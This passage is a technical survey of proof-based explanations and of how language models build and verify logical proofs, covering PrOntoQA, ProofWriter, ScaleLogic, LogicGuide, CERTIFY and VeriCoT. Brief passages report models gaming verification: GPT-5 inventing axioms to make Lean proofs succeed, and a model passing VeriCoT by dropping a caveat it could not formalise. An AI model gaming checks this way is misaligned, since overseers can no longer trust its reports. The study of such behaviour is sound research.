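*In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four studies of whether people understand proofs better as trees or as text. The proofs were about ontologies, and the researchers wrote them by hand to resemble the output of existing programs.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 16 students | tree or text, short or long | short proofs rated easier |
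| II | 101 | general reasoning test and proof tasks | test explained 30% of the variation in proof scores |
| III | 173 | tree or text, static or interactive | trees ranked above text, no significant difference in scores |
| IV | 108 | tree or text | no advantage found for either |

In the first study, each student saw all four combinations of format and length, with a different medical proof for each. One proof led to the absurd conclusion that amputating a finger is also amputating the hand. Students explained the proofs aloud on video, and a logic expert rated their understanding. The students also ranked the versions from 1 (easiest) to 4. The median rank was 1.5 for short trees, 2 for both short text and long trees, and 3.5 for long text. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem with using proofs about real-world topics. A participant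 who noticed an odd premise, such as "every artist is a professional", would stop thinking about how the conclusion followed.

The later studies therefore used invented words or letters. In Study III, people could reveal the interactive trees one node at a time. They answered questions such as which statement could correctly replace a step. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, and about 61% of participants had never worked with propositional logic. Scores this low could easily have hidden a real difference between the formats. Study IV used easier proofs, but the average was still 2.30 out of 6. The reasoning test also no longer predicted the scores, so the researchers did not compare groups of different ability.

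Alrabbaa and colleagues suspect that some paid online participants rushed through the questions. They also leave open whether people understand more from a full proof than from a list of the premises it uses. That comparison would test more directly whether the intermediate steps help.

The preference for trees may not hold for other material either. In *STL* (2023), people checked formal descriptions of how a system should behave. They tended to prefer text to trees and formulas, but again their performance did not differ significantly between formats.

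### Putting mined rules into English

Rules mined from a knowledge graph are often hard to read because the graph's labels are long and obscure. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) asked language models to translate rules that AMIE had mined from Freebase into natural language. Three annotators with experience of formal logic rated the translations of 100 rules from 1 to 5 for correctness and clarity, without knowing which model had written each one. Correctness meant including every part of the rule in the right logical relation, and clarity meant being natural and easy to understand.

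| Model and prompt | Correctness | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, basic prompt | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the type of each variable | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.67 | 4.70 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same main title, describes the step-by-step prompt. The model first identifies the parts of the rule, chooses a type for each variable and interprets each atom, and then writes the sentence.

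Choosing the wrong type can change the meaning. When Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li removed the type information and gave the model three examples of each rule instead, the average correctness was 4.53. But for a rule about competitors at tournaments, all three examples involved tennis, and the model described the rule as being about tennis players when it covered professional athletes in general. A proof checker would not detect this error, because it checks only the formal rule, not the English sentence. MYCIN's fixed templates avoided this risk, but only for rules written in its small vocabulary.

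The ratings measure how well a sentence expresses a rule, and a clear sentence can express a poor rule. One mined rule is that rocket engines that use hydrogen peroxide as the oxidiser are made by NPO Energomash. This is easy to read, but a reader can't tell whether the rule has an engineering reason or only reflects a pattern in Freebase's records. The annotators separately rated how logical the rules were, with an average of 2.58 out of 3. They had training in the graph's notation, so their ratings don't show how well a newcomer would understand the translations.

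### Did the system use this proof?

Suppose an embedding method ranks Portuguese first among Anna's likely languages, and a second program then produces the usual proof tree for that answer. A checker accepts the tree, so the answer follows from the rules and facts. But the embedding method calculated its score from lists of numbers and never used R1 or R2. It might rank Portuguese first for almost everyone because Portuguese is the most common language in the graph. The proof would still be valid for Anna, but it would not help anyone predict the method's answer for someone in Helsinki.

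"The answer follows from these premises" and "the system gave this answer because of these premises" are separate claims. A proof built after the system has answered supports only the first. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) cover the second under fidelity, the requirement that an explanation accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a program should generate explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems, because text written in advance can become wrong when the program changes.

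In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argue that a good explanation often has to reorganise the system's actual reasoning and add information. They consider traces more useful to the engineers who maintain a system than to the people who use it. A reconstructed proof may be enough for a user deciding whether to accept an answer, but an engineer who wants to fix an error or predict the next one needs to know what the system did.

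Human experts don't always know the causes of their own conclusions either. According to Clancey, doctors often struggled to say why the rules they followed were correct, and their slow, tentative answers did not seem to describe steps they had consciously taken. A false explanation can also be useful. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since rejected this explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule.

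If a forward-chaining engine records the rule it uses at each step, its proof tree both proves the answer and shows how the engine derived it. A tree that Soufflé finds by searching backwards also proves the answer, but it may not match the engine's original derivation. When a system combines evidence from several rules, as MYCIN did, one branch may account for only part of the final score.

Removing a premise tests whether a system depends on it. If the system still answers "Portuguese" without `lives_in(anna, porto)`, it did not need that fact, but it may have used it. If Anna also has a home in Lisbon, the system could have reasoned from Porto the first time and from Lisbon the second. Removing both homes from the premises would show whether the answer depended on her having at least one of them.

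## How well do language models build proofs from given rules?

A language model with a short list of facts and rules in its prompt can usually apply one rule correctly. Building a whole proof is harder, because the model must also choose which rule to apply next and find every rule it needs. Researchers measure this with artificial problems that supply all the necessary facts and rules, so a program can work out the right answer and grade each step. The experiments cover models from GPT-3 to several from 2026. Many are small, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes.

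### Problems with gradable steps

In 2021 Oyvind Tafjord, Bhavana Dalvi and Peter Clark released ProofWriter, a collection of problems that state facts and rules in simple English and come with proofs. According to *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026), ProofWriter and an earlier paper from the same group gave the first evidence that neural networks could do this kind of deduction, even when the proofs were deeper than those they were trained on. Later researchers found that such networks often relied on accidental features of the problems. For example, if problems with more rules are more often provable, a network can do better than chance by counting rules.

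Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Each problem has a chain of three to ten concepts, some with extra properties, and exactly one proof. In logical notation, part of one problem is:

```
cat(fae)
carnivore(X) ← cat(X)
mammal(X) ← carnivore(X)
not_herbivorous(X) ← carnivore(X)
```

The question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. If we treat `not_herbivorous` as an ordinary relation, these are all definite clauses. The model answers in English, and a program translates each sentence back into logic and grades the step.

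| Step | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is not herbivorous" | correct |
| from "Fae is a cat" straight to "Fae is not herbivorous" | valid, but skips a step |
| from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" | valid but misleading, because the proof does not need it |
| from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a cat" | invalid, because no rule leads in that direction |

The results are for older models, GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT. Both were good at individual steps, even when the concepts were invented or the rules were false in the real world, but they were weak at planning. When several rules applied, they sometimes chose a misleading one and often never completed the proof. Forward chaining would also derive that Fae is a mammal, but this would do no harm because the program would still apply the other rule later. The models made fewer mistakes when the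 rules agreed with real zoology, so some of their success probably came from what they had already learned about animals.

Across these experiments, the share of right answers matched the share of correct proofs more closely when Saparov and He counted proofs with skipped steps as correct. A Datalog proof checker would reject those proofs, so someone would have to fill in the missing steps before using one as a certificate.

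### Why one pass through a network is not enough

Current language models are mostly transformers, neural networks that process a text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text collect information from other positions at the same time. If the model has to answer immediately, it can't do more rounds of dependent work than it has layers. Forward chaining needs one round for each stage, so a long enough chain of rules will need more rounds than any fixed number of layers allows.

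A network could save rounds by combining rules with each other before it applies them to any facts:

```
given      b ← a     c ← b     d ← c     e ← d
round 1    c ← a     d ← b     e ← c
round 2    e ← a
```

Each round doubles the distance that a rule covers, so a chain of 64 rules takes only six rounds. But this works well only if each rule has one condition. With several conditions per rule, the number of conditions in the combined rules can grow exponentially.

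Deciding whether an atom follows from definite clauses without variables is P-complete, so if a fixed number of parallel rounds were enough for this problem, it would be enough for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that a fixed number is not enough for all of those problems. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer every Horn query correctly in one pass, though it could still answer all queries up to some size.

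Writing out the steps removes this limit. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Once the text contains "Anna is a resident of Portugal", the model can look up that result and only has to apply R2. The number of rounds grows with the length of the text. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

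### Horn queries with and without written steps

Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch to answer "provable" or "unprovable", either immediately or after writing out the atoms they derived. The training problems had no variables. They had up to 30 atoms, one to three conditions per rule and a depth of at most 6. The depth of a provable query is the stage at which forward chaining first derives it, and the depth of an unprovable query is the last stage that adds a new atom.

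The randomly generated problems contained shortcuts to the answer. For example, the number of rules had a correlation of 0.28 with whether the query was provable. Adding a near-copy of each problem with the opposite answer reduced this correlation to 0.02. The table gives the percentage of right answers on problems from a different generator, where guessing would score 50%.

| Layers | Immediate answer, depth up to 6 | Written steps, depth up to 6 | Immediate answer, depth 7–12 | Written steps, depth 7–12 |
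| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

At the depths used in training, networks with enough layers did as well answering immediately as they did with written reasoning. At greater depths, written reasoning still gave better results. Larger problems were difficult either way. On problems with up to 60 atoms and depths of 7 to 12, the 128-layer network scored 78% answering immediately and 83% with written reasoning.

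Forward chaining through six stages should need about six layers, but the networks needed 48 before their immediate answers stayed within one percentage point of the written ones at every depth up to 6. Vompa and Tammet have no full explanation for this, but they found signs that the networks use more than one method. When every rule had one condition, the answer to a query of depth d became readable from the internal state of an 8-layer network after about log₂ d layers, which suggests that the network combined rules. When every rule had three conditions, the answer became readable after about d layers, as expected from forward chaining. Four-layer networks correctly answered 92% of depth-5 problems with one condition per rule, but 65% of those with three.

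The networks learned to answer immediately largely because they also learned to write the steps. Without that joint training, extra layers did not help, and networks scored 66% with 8 layers, 54% with 16 and 62% with 32 on the same test at depths up to 6.

These networks had an easier task than a general-purpose model, because each input token was labelled with its role, such as fact, condition or conclusion. Vompa and Tammet also tested open models with about 30 billion parameters on the same kinds of problem. When these models answered immediately, they did no better than chance on problems from the second generator from depth 2 onwards. When Qwen3 30B wrote out its steps, it stayed above 90% on both kinds of problem at depths up to 6. Asking such a model for only a yes or no therefore tests something quite different from its ability to build a proof.

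### Deeper proofs and richer rules

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much training it takes to extend the proofs, using a problem generator called ScaleLogic. Each problem offers four candidate conclusions, only one of which has a proof. For each of the other three, the generator builds a proof in the same way and then damages one of its premises, for instance by deleting it. A model has to look for a proof of each candidate, and guessing is right 25% of the time.

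They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts with the right final answer more likely, whatever steps they contain. The number of training steps T that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy closely followed a power law in the proof depth D:

```
T ∝ D^γ
```

| Rules allowed | γ | Extra training if the depth doubles |
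| --- | --- | --- |
| one condition per rule | 1.05 | 2.1 times as much |
| several conditions per rule | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| also "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| also "or" in conclusions, and variables | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

The first two rows cover definite Horn clauses. For rules with one condition, training reached proofs of depth 96, and each extra level took nearly the same amount of training. For rules with several conditions, repeated runs gave an exponent of 1.70 when the model trained on all depths from the start, 1.33 when the depth rose gradually, and 2.36 when every problem had the full depth. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern with slightly lower exponents.

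Wang and colleagues argue that language models do poorly on long proofs because of their training and data, not their architecture. Their results support this for the depths they tried. In the richest logic, models trained on depths up to 12 or 14 did well on somewhat deeper problems, but did no better than guessing at about three times the trained depth. A forward-chaining program for Datalog has no such limit, because it applies the same procedure at every depth.

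Wang and colleagues also tested six larger models without special training, again in the richest logic, with 30 problems at each depth from 4 to 32. GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which write long chains of thought before answering, did better on deeper proofs but declined markedly beyond depth 12. Only Qwen3.5-397B matched the trained 4-billion-parameter model at depth 28, where that model was right 40% of the time. These problems include "or" and "not", so the same models would probably manage deeper proofs with Horn clauses alone. With 30 problems per depth, small differences between the models mean little.

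### Valid steps and wasted steps

Rewarding only the final answer could teach a model to guess well while writing nonsense in its reasoning steps. To check for this, Wang and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers from the model they had trained on the richest logic up to depth 8. From the 1,768 correct answers, they extracted simple statements such as "Alice is a mammal" and used a theorem prover to test whether each statement followed from the problem's facts and rules. For comparison, they did the same with a copy of the model that had learned by imitating correct proofs.

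| | Rewarded for right answers | Imitated correct proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements per correct answer | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Statements that follow from the problem | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Answers supported by earlier statements | 89.4% | 97.7% |

Most of the reasoning was sound, although nobody had rewarded it for being sound. But an average correct answer still contained almost three unsupported statements (5.4% of 50.5). The test is also more lenient than a proof checker, because it accepts a statement that follows from the problem even if no single rule derives it from the lines before it. However, the authors point out that the 89.4% may be too low, since their program could count valid arguments by elimination as unsupported.

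The model that learned from rewards wrote nearly eight times as many statements as the one that imitated proofs. Some of the extra statements were unavoidable, because the model had to examine four candidates without knowing which one had a proof. But models also derive facts that are irrelevant to the question. Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* by comparing a model's proof with the shortest one. Suppose the given facts include `lives_in(bruno, porto)` as well as the facts about Anna. The shortest proof that Anna speaks Portuguese has two derived atoms. A model that also works out Bruno's country and language derives four, so its efficiency is 2/4, or 50%.

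They applied this to school arithmetic problems, which they translated into rules about quantities. They then added irrelevant facts that allowed further irrelevant conclusions. One extra fact from the same subject area often reduced accuracy, and more facts reduced it further. The models usually did better on equally long problems in which everything was relevant, so length was not the main cause of the drop.

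When about half of the facts were irrelevant, about half of the statements the models derived were irrelevant too. The models wasted the most effort on facts that shared a name or an object with the question, such as other facts about Ryan or about cats when the question was how many cats Ryan has. Following such overlaps is often a sensible way to search, and the authors think the models sometimes benefit from it. Backward chaining has a more reliable guide because it considers only rules whose heads match a current subgoal.

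True but irrelevant steps do not make a proof invalid, because a checker can ignore them. However, they lengthen the text, and each one is another chance for a mistake.

### Training on the steps of a search

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to avoid these detours. They adapted A\*, a search algorithm from 1968, to forward chaining. For each known atom, the program adds the height of the atom's shallowest proof to an estimate of how many more steps lead from there to the goal. It always processes the atom with the lowest total next. If the estimates are never too high, and never make the total fall along a proof, the program finds a proof of the least height.

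They compared three estimates of the remaining distance to a proof. The simplest is always zero, so it gives the search no guidance. The second treats each condition of a rule as sufficient by itself, which makes it easy to calculate. The third is the exact distance, which the program can compute only by solving the problem first. For each training problem, they wrote out the steps of the search in English as an example for the model to imitate.

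The trained models were the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The test problems came from ProofWriter, restricted to provable goals with proofs of height 3 or more. A proof scored zero if any step it depended on was wrong. Before training, both models scored close to 0% and often made up rules. After training, the best version of the 3-billion-parameter model proved 93.5% of the goals, with an efficiency of 97.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model given only examples in its prompt, proved 79.6%, with an efficiency of 94.3%.

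Training models to imitate the search with the best distance estimate did not always give the best results. On ProofWriter, models that imitated A\* proved more goals than models that imitated the undirected search. On DeepRD, a set of longer problems with many more wrong turns, models that imitated the undirected search were the most accurate but wrote inefficient proofs. Models that imitated the search with exact distances wrote efficient proofs when they succeeded, but succeeded much less often. A model imitating that search has to make choices based on information it doesn't have. Opedal and colleagues suggest that the exact distance is hard to learn when there is a lot to search, and expect more training data to help.

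In the reinforcement learning that followed, rewarding all correct proofs equally gave the highest accuracy on ProofWriter. Giving efficient proofs a larger reward made proofs shorter but reduced accuracy. The efficiency figures cover only the problems a model solved, so a model can look efficient by solving only the easy ones.

Imitation can also damage a model's other abilities. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the copy of Qwen3-4B that imitated correct proofs scored 97.3% on new logic problems, while the copy that learned from rewards scored 90.3%. But the imitating copy's average on eight tests of mathematics and science fell from 49.4 to 24.1, while the other copy's rose to 55.7. This loss may not matter for a program that only writes proofs, but it would for a general assistant.

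### A checker in the loop

Vompa and Tammet sorted the errors in their networks' written reasoning into hallucinated deductions, where the network writes an atom that does not follow, and missed deductions, where it overlooks one that does. PrOntoQA describes a third problem, valid steps that do not help prove the goal. A checker that examines the finished proof can reject a hallucinated deduction, but by then the model may have based many further steps on it. Two systems instead intervene while the model is working.

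LogicGuide, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2023, prevents invalid steps. The model first translates the facts and rules into formal notation. Whenever the model marks the start of a formal deduction, a logic program computes every statement that follows in one step and blocks any token that would not continue one of them. Given the three facts about Anna and rules R1 and R2, the model's first new atom could only be `resident_of(anna, portugal)`. If the facts also placed Bruno in Porto, the model could derive either Anna's country or Bruno's first.

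This rules out hallucinated deductions in the formal steps, but the model still chooses which steps to take. It can derive facts about Bruno instead of Anna, or stop before it reaches the goal. The planning errors of GPT-3 and InstructGPT were mostly of this kind, so LogicGuide would have allowed many of them. LogicGuide also checks steps against the model's own translation of the rules. If the model leaves out a condition, LogicGuide will allow steps that the original rule does not support.

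LogicTree, which Kang He and Kaushik Roy presented in 2025, deals mainly with planning. An ordinary program runs the search and gives the language model small tasks, such as finding a rule that fits a given fact, deriving the conclusion, or judging whether the result settles the question. The program stores what the model has derived and returns to other options after a dead end, so a misleading step wastes time but doesn't end the proof. The verifier is also a language model, so it can accept an invalid step or fail to recognise a finished proof. A rule that the model overlooks may also stay unused.

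A symbolic checker could reduce the remaining errors in both systems. For a positive answer, it can verify the proof tree. Missed deductions do the most harm in negative answers, because overlooking one rule can turn "provable" into "unprovable". For these answers, the checker can test whether the given facts and derived atoms satisfy every rule, as it would for an engine's output. If they don't, it can report the missed rule to the language model.

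With all these checks in place, the logic program does most of the deduction. If the facts and rules are already in Datalog, an ordinary engine would find the proof without a language model. The model is useful because people usually write facts and rules in English.

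## Can a proof tree certify an answer to a question in ordinary language?

A proof tree can certify that an answer follows from a set of formal facts and rules. If those facts and rules came from English text, a person or a language model had to translate them, and a proof checker can't check whether the translation is right. Several systems from 2026 combine language models with mechanical deduction. When these systems produced false proofs, researchers mostly traced the fault to misread text, not to the deduction.

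### From a question to a checked answer

Suppose someone asks, "What is the official language of the country where Anna lives?", and a system has to answer using a large collection of web pages. It can do this in five stages.

| Stage | For the question about Anna | What does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split the question into required facts | her town, the town's country, that country's official language | language model |
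| Find text that may state each fact | pages about Anna, Porto and Portugal | search engine |
| Read the text and record each fact | `lives_in(anna, porto)` and two others | language model |
| Derive the answer | forward chaining reaches `portuguese` | ordinary program |
| Check the derivation | every step matches a rule | ordinary program |

The last two stages are mechanical, and a verified checker can confirm their result. The first three depend on a model's judgement or on the quality of a search. A search that misses a page usually does little harm, because the system then has no proof and can decline to answer. Misreading a page is worse, since it can lead to a valid proof of a wrong answer.

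### How CERTIFY decides whether it has enough evidence

A system that answers from search results has to decide after each search whether to answer, search again or give up. Often a language model makes this decision by reviewing everything found so far. It can easily overlook one missing but necessary fact when the pages mention all the right people and places. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes CERTIFY, a system that makes the decision with Horn clauses.

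CERTIFY first asks a model to split the question, without showing it any pages. For Anna, the parts would be "In which town does Anna live?", "Which country is #1 in?" and "What is the official language of #2?", where #1 and #2 stand for the earlier answers. With the answers filled in, these requirements become rules:

```
town(porto)           ←  stated_town(porto)
country(portugal)     ←  town(porto), stated_country(portugal)
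language(portuguese)  ←  country(portugal), stated_language(portuguese)
```

The atom `stated_town(porto)` means that some passage gives Porto as Anna's town. The rules come from the question and the `stated` atoms from the passages.

CERTIFY works through the requirements in order. Once it has Porto, it searches for "Which country is Porto in?" and retrieves five passages. If it still has no answer, it retrieves five more, and then another ten. A model reads one passage at a time and either gives a short answer to that requirement or marks the passage as having none. If the answers differ, CERTIFY takes the one that the most passages support.

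The most common error is to take a fact from a passage about something else, often something with a similar name. For example, using a passage about Porto Alegre instead of Porto would wrongly place Anna in Brazil. CERTIFY accepts a passage immediately if every word of its title occurs in the requirement. The Porto Alegre passage fails this test because "Alegre" does not occur there. If no passage for a step passes, a model rechecks up to two of them to see whether either gives the answer for exactly the thing in question. If neither does, CERTIFY declines to answer.

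Forward chaining then shows whether the answer follows. If it does, CERTIFY removes each passage in turn and restores it only if the answer no longer follows. One round is enough, because a passage that was necessary in a larger set is still necessary in a smaller one. No passage in the final set is superfluous, although a different selection could be smaller. The certificate consists of these passages and the derivation, and a model writes the answer from it.

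If the answer doesn't follow, CERTIFY abstains and reports the missing fact. For example, when no passage gives Porto's country, the user sees the open question "Which country is Porto in?" and can look it up. The official language is also missing, but only because nobody can look for it before knowing the country.

Comparisons need a rule with two conditions. One test question was whether *Je Fais Le Mort* or *Red Roses, Red Lips, Red Wine* has the later-born director. CERTIFY found that the directors were Jean-Paul Salomé, born in 1960, and Paul Martin, born in 1899, and chose *Je Fais Le Mort*. When the collection lacked a necessary passage, CERTIFY abstained and named "When was Jean-Paul Salomé born?" as the question it couldn't answer, while three other search systems answered anyway. Zhang and Sun drew this case from those that CERTIFY got right and at least two other systems got wrong.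 They prove that a method that records only that each date is relevant to the answer can't distinguish "both dates are necessary" from "either date is enough".

A model compares the two dates. The comparison appears as one step in the derivation, but no program does the arithmetic.

### The conditions of the guarantee

Zhang and Sun prove that CERTIFY's decision is right under three conditions:

1. The search finds passages that together state every necessary fact.
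2. The requirements are the right ones for the question.
3. The model reads every retrieved passage correctly, and each requirement that needs a passage has only one true answer.

If all three hold, CERTIFY can derive the answer and will abstain only when its check on names rejects a good passage. When it does answer, its passages contain every required fact. For this second part of the guarantee, the model only has to be right about the passages CERTIFY accepted. The guarantee does not cover the final answer, because a model writes it and can make a mistake.

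### Questions with the evidence removed

To test the decisions, Zhang and Sun needed questions whose answers were absent from the collection. They took questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two test sets in which each answer depends on several Wikipedia passages. They paired each question with an identically worded copy and deleted the passages stating one necessary fact from the copy's collection. A model then searched for other passages that stated the same fact, and they deleted those too. They left out questions that either of two models could answer from memory. The final test had 427 pairs from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 661 from MuSiQue.

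A decision counts as right if the system answers the original correctly or abstains on the copy. A system that never answers therefore scores 50%. The table compares CERTIFY with a model that reads the top five search results and Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning. The first two columns of figures cover all 800 test questions in each set, and the last two cover the pairs.

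| Test set and method | Answered correctly | Correct when it answers | Copies answered | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA: top five results | 31.8% | 50.2% | 32.8% | 44.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA: Search-R1 | 70.2% | 72.1% | 90.4% | 38.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA: CERTIFY | 73.0% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 78.7% |
| MuSiQue: top five results | 17.9% | 41.8% | 20.7% | 47.8% |
| MuSiQue: Search-R1 | 47.2% | 51.9% | 81.5% | 32.1% |
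| MuSiQue: CERTIFY | 30.8% | 74.5% | 7.6% | 60.4% |

On MuSiQue, Search-R1 answered many more questions correctly than CERTIFY, but it also answered four out of five of the questions it had no evidence for. Which system is better depends on how often the evidence is missing. An even split of answerable and unanswerable questions favours a cautious system. Zhang and Sun calculate that CERTIFY makes more correct decisions if at least 19% of the questions are unanswerable on MuSiQue, or at least 1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

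The certificate also helped the model that writes the answer. On the answerable questions that CERTIFY attempted, the model answered 80.0% correctly when given the certificate and 56.7% when given everything the search had found. Most of this improvement probably comes from leaving out irrelevant passages. On a subset of these questions, giving the model the trimmed passages without the derivation raised accuracy from 59.3% to 74.0%. Larger models also improved, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash going from 73.5% to 89.5%.

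When CERTIFY abstained on a copy, it usually identified the missing fact correctly. Zhang and Sun could test this for 59% of those abstentions. In 87.6% of the tested cases, the fact it named was the one they had deleted, whereas a random choice would have been right 48.2% of the time.

### How much of this is due to the logic?

Zhang and Sun gave a strong language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, everything CERTIFY had retrieved and asked whether it was sufficient. On the same answers, Gemini's decisions were about as accurate as those CERTIFY made with Horn clauses. Search-R1 also matched CERTIFY once it kept only the answers for which Gemini classified the evidence as sufficient.

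Another comparison suggests that reading the passages one requirement at a time matters more than the deduction. Qwen3-8B, the model that does the reading in CERTIFY, got 52.9% of its decisions on 2WikiMultiHopQA right when it was given the retrieved passages and the list of requirements, and 75.8% right when it was given a table of the accepted answers to each requirement. Forward chaining on the same table scored 78.7%, and on MuSiQue it had no advantage over the model. For a simple chain of lookups, the Horn rules amount to a checklist on which every item needs an accepted passage. They differ from a checklist when a fact has alternative derivations or the answer depends on a comparison.

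The deduction needs no model, but preparing for it requires model calls. CERTIFY made 17 calls per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22 on MuSiQue, compared with 4 for Search-R1. In return, the user gets a derivation to inspect and the name of the missing fact, neither of which a judgement of "sufficient" provides.

### Where the false certificates came from

The first condition of the guarantee, that the search finds all the evidence, held for 95.1% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions but only 52.8% of the MuSiQue questions. The second condition seems to be less of a problem, because CERTIFY's decisions did not improve when Zhang and Sun replaced the model's requirements with ones based on the test sets' own annotations.

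The third condition, correct reading, failed often. Gemini graded the passages behind CERTIFY's answers to answerable questions and judged that at least one passage did not state the required fact in 14% of the certificates for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 31% of those for MuSiQue. For the unanswerable copies that CERTIFY answered, the figures were 77% and 52%. DeepSeek graded the same material and found fewer errors, so the exact rates are uncertain. The check on names reduced the share of unanswerable copies that CERTIFY answered on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 20.6% to 8.2%.

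Similar names cause more trouble in a larger collection. Zhang and Sun repeated the test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, using only questions whose evidence was definitely in the collection. CERTIFY's decisions were correct 63.7% of the time on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 50.0% on MuSiQue, where never answering would have done as well.

The deduction made no such errors. Given exact facts and rules, forward chaining found every set of necessary events in the logs of a text-based game and every provable answer in the rule problems of ProofWriter.

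### A valid proof of a misread sentence

Suppose a page about Anna reads, "Anna is from Porto and works as an architect in Helsinki." A model looks for her home town and records `lives_in(anna, porto)`. The rest of the proof that she speaks Portuguese is the familiar tree, and the checker accepts the proof.

The conclusion is probably true, since someone from Porto is likely to speak Portuguese. But `resident_of(anna, portugal)` is false, and any other proof that uses it, such as one about where she pays tax, may have a false conclusion. Checking only the final answer would not reveal the mistake.

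CERTIFY's check on names would not catch this mistake either. The page is titled "Anna", and that word occurs in "In which town does Anna live?", so the passage is about the right person, but the relation between Anna and Porto is wrong. With a correct reading, CERTIFY would have answered "Finnish and Swedish", if it also found the facts about Finland.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) distinguishes a valid proof, which the proof assistant Lean accepts, from a faithful formalisation, which preserves the meaning of the English premises. A proof can be valid even when the formalisation is unfaithful. In the paper's experiments, models rarely distorted the translation to make a proof succeed when they wrote the two together, even under conditions designed to encourage it. When translation and proof were separate stages, GPT-5 sometimes invented axioms while writing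 the proof, which a program can detect by comparing the axioms before and after that stage. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, and another language model acting as a judge did not detect the errors.

### Checking a model's reasoning step by step

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A model translates each step into first-order logic, and a solver tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the model looks for another premise in the source text or common knowledge.

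In VeriCoT's example, a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The reasoning includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", which doesn't follow from his birth year alone. VeriCoT adds the premise that someone's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth, which makes the step follow. The user can read this premise and decide whether to accept it.

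VeriCoT reports three kinds of failure. A step is ungrounded if the system finds no premises that support it, contradictory if it conflicts with earlier statements, and untranslatable if the logic can't express it. Ungrounded steps were the most common. The table shows how often the reasoning passed and how often the answer was right when it did. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so newer models would probably do better.

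| Questions | Reasoning passed | Answer right if it passed | Answer right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter (artificial rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

Passing the proof check is good evidence that an answer is right on the artificial problems, but it adds little evidence on the biomedical questions, where three quarters of the reasoning fails the check.

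VeriCoT has no separate test of whether a formula means the same as its English sentence. It checks that the formula is well formed and doesn't contradict earlier ones, and it can use a second prompt to have a model check whether the source supports each premise. Between 87% and 96% of the premises from source texts passed the model's check. If the source reads "Anna is from Porto", VeriCoT might add the premise that people live where they are from, which a reader would reject. It might also record "Anna lives in Porto" as a premise from the text, and then only the model's check could catch the error. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that the English reasoning or the premises are correct.

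When the model received VeriCoT's feedback on what had failed, its revised reasoning passed more often, but the answers that passed were slightly less likely to be right. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.6%, while the share of right answers among those that passed fell from 94.1% to 90.4%. A model can also pass by removing statements that VeriCoT can't translate into logic. In a tax case, the model wrote that "there might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT's logic could not express. The revised reasoning left this out and passed. The caveat was unnecessary in that case, but a similar one could matter in other legal arguments.

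### Proof trees with separately translated steps

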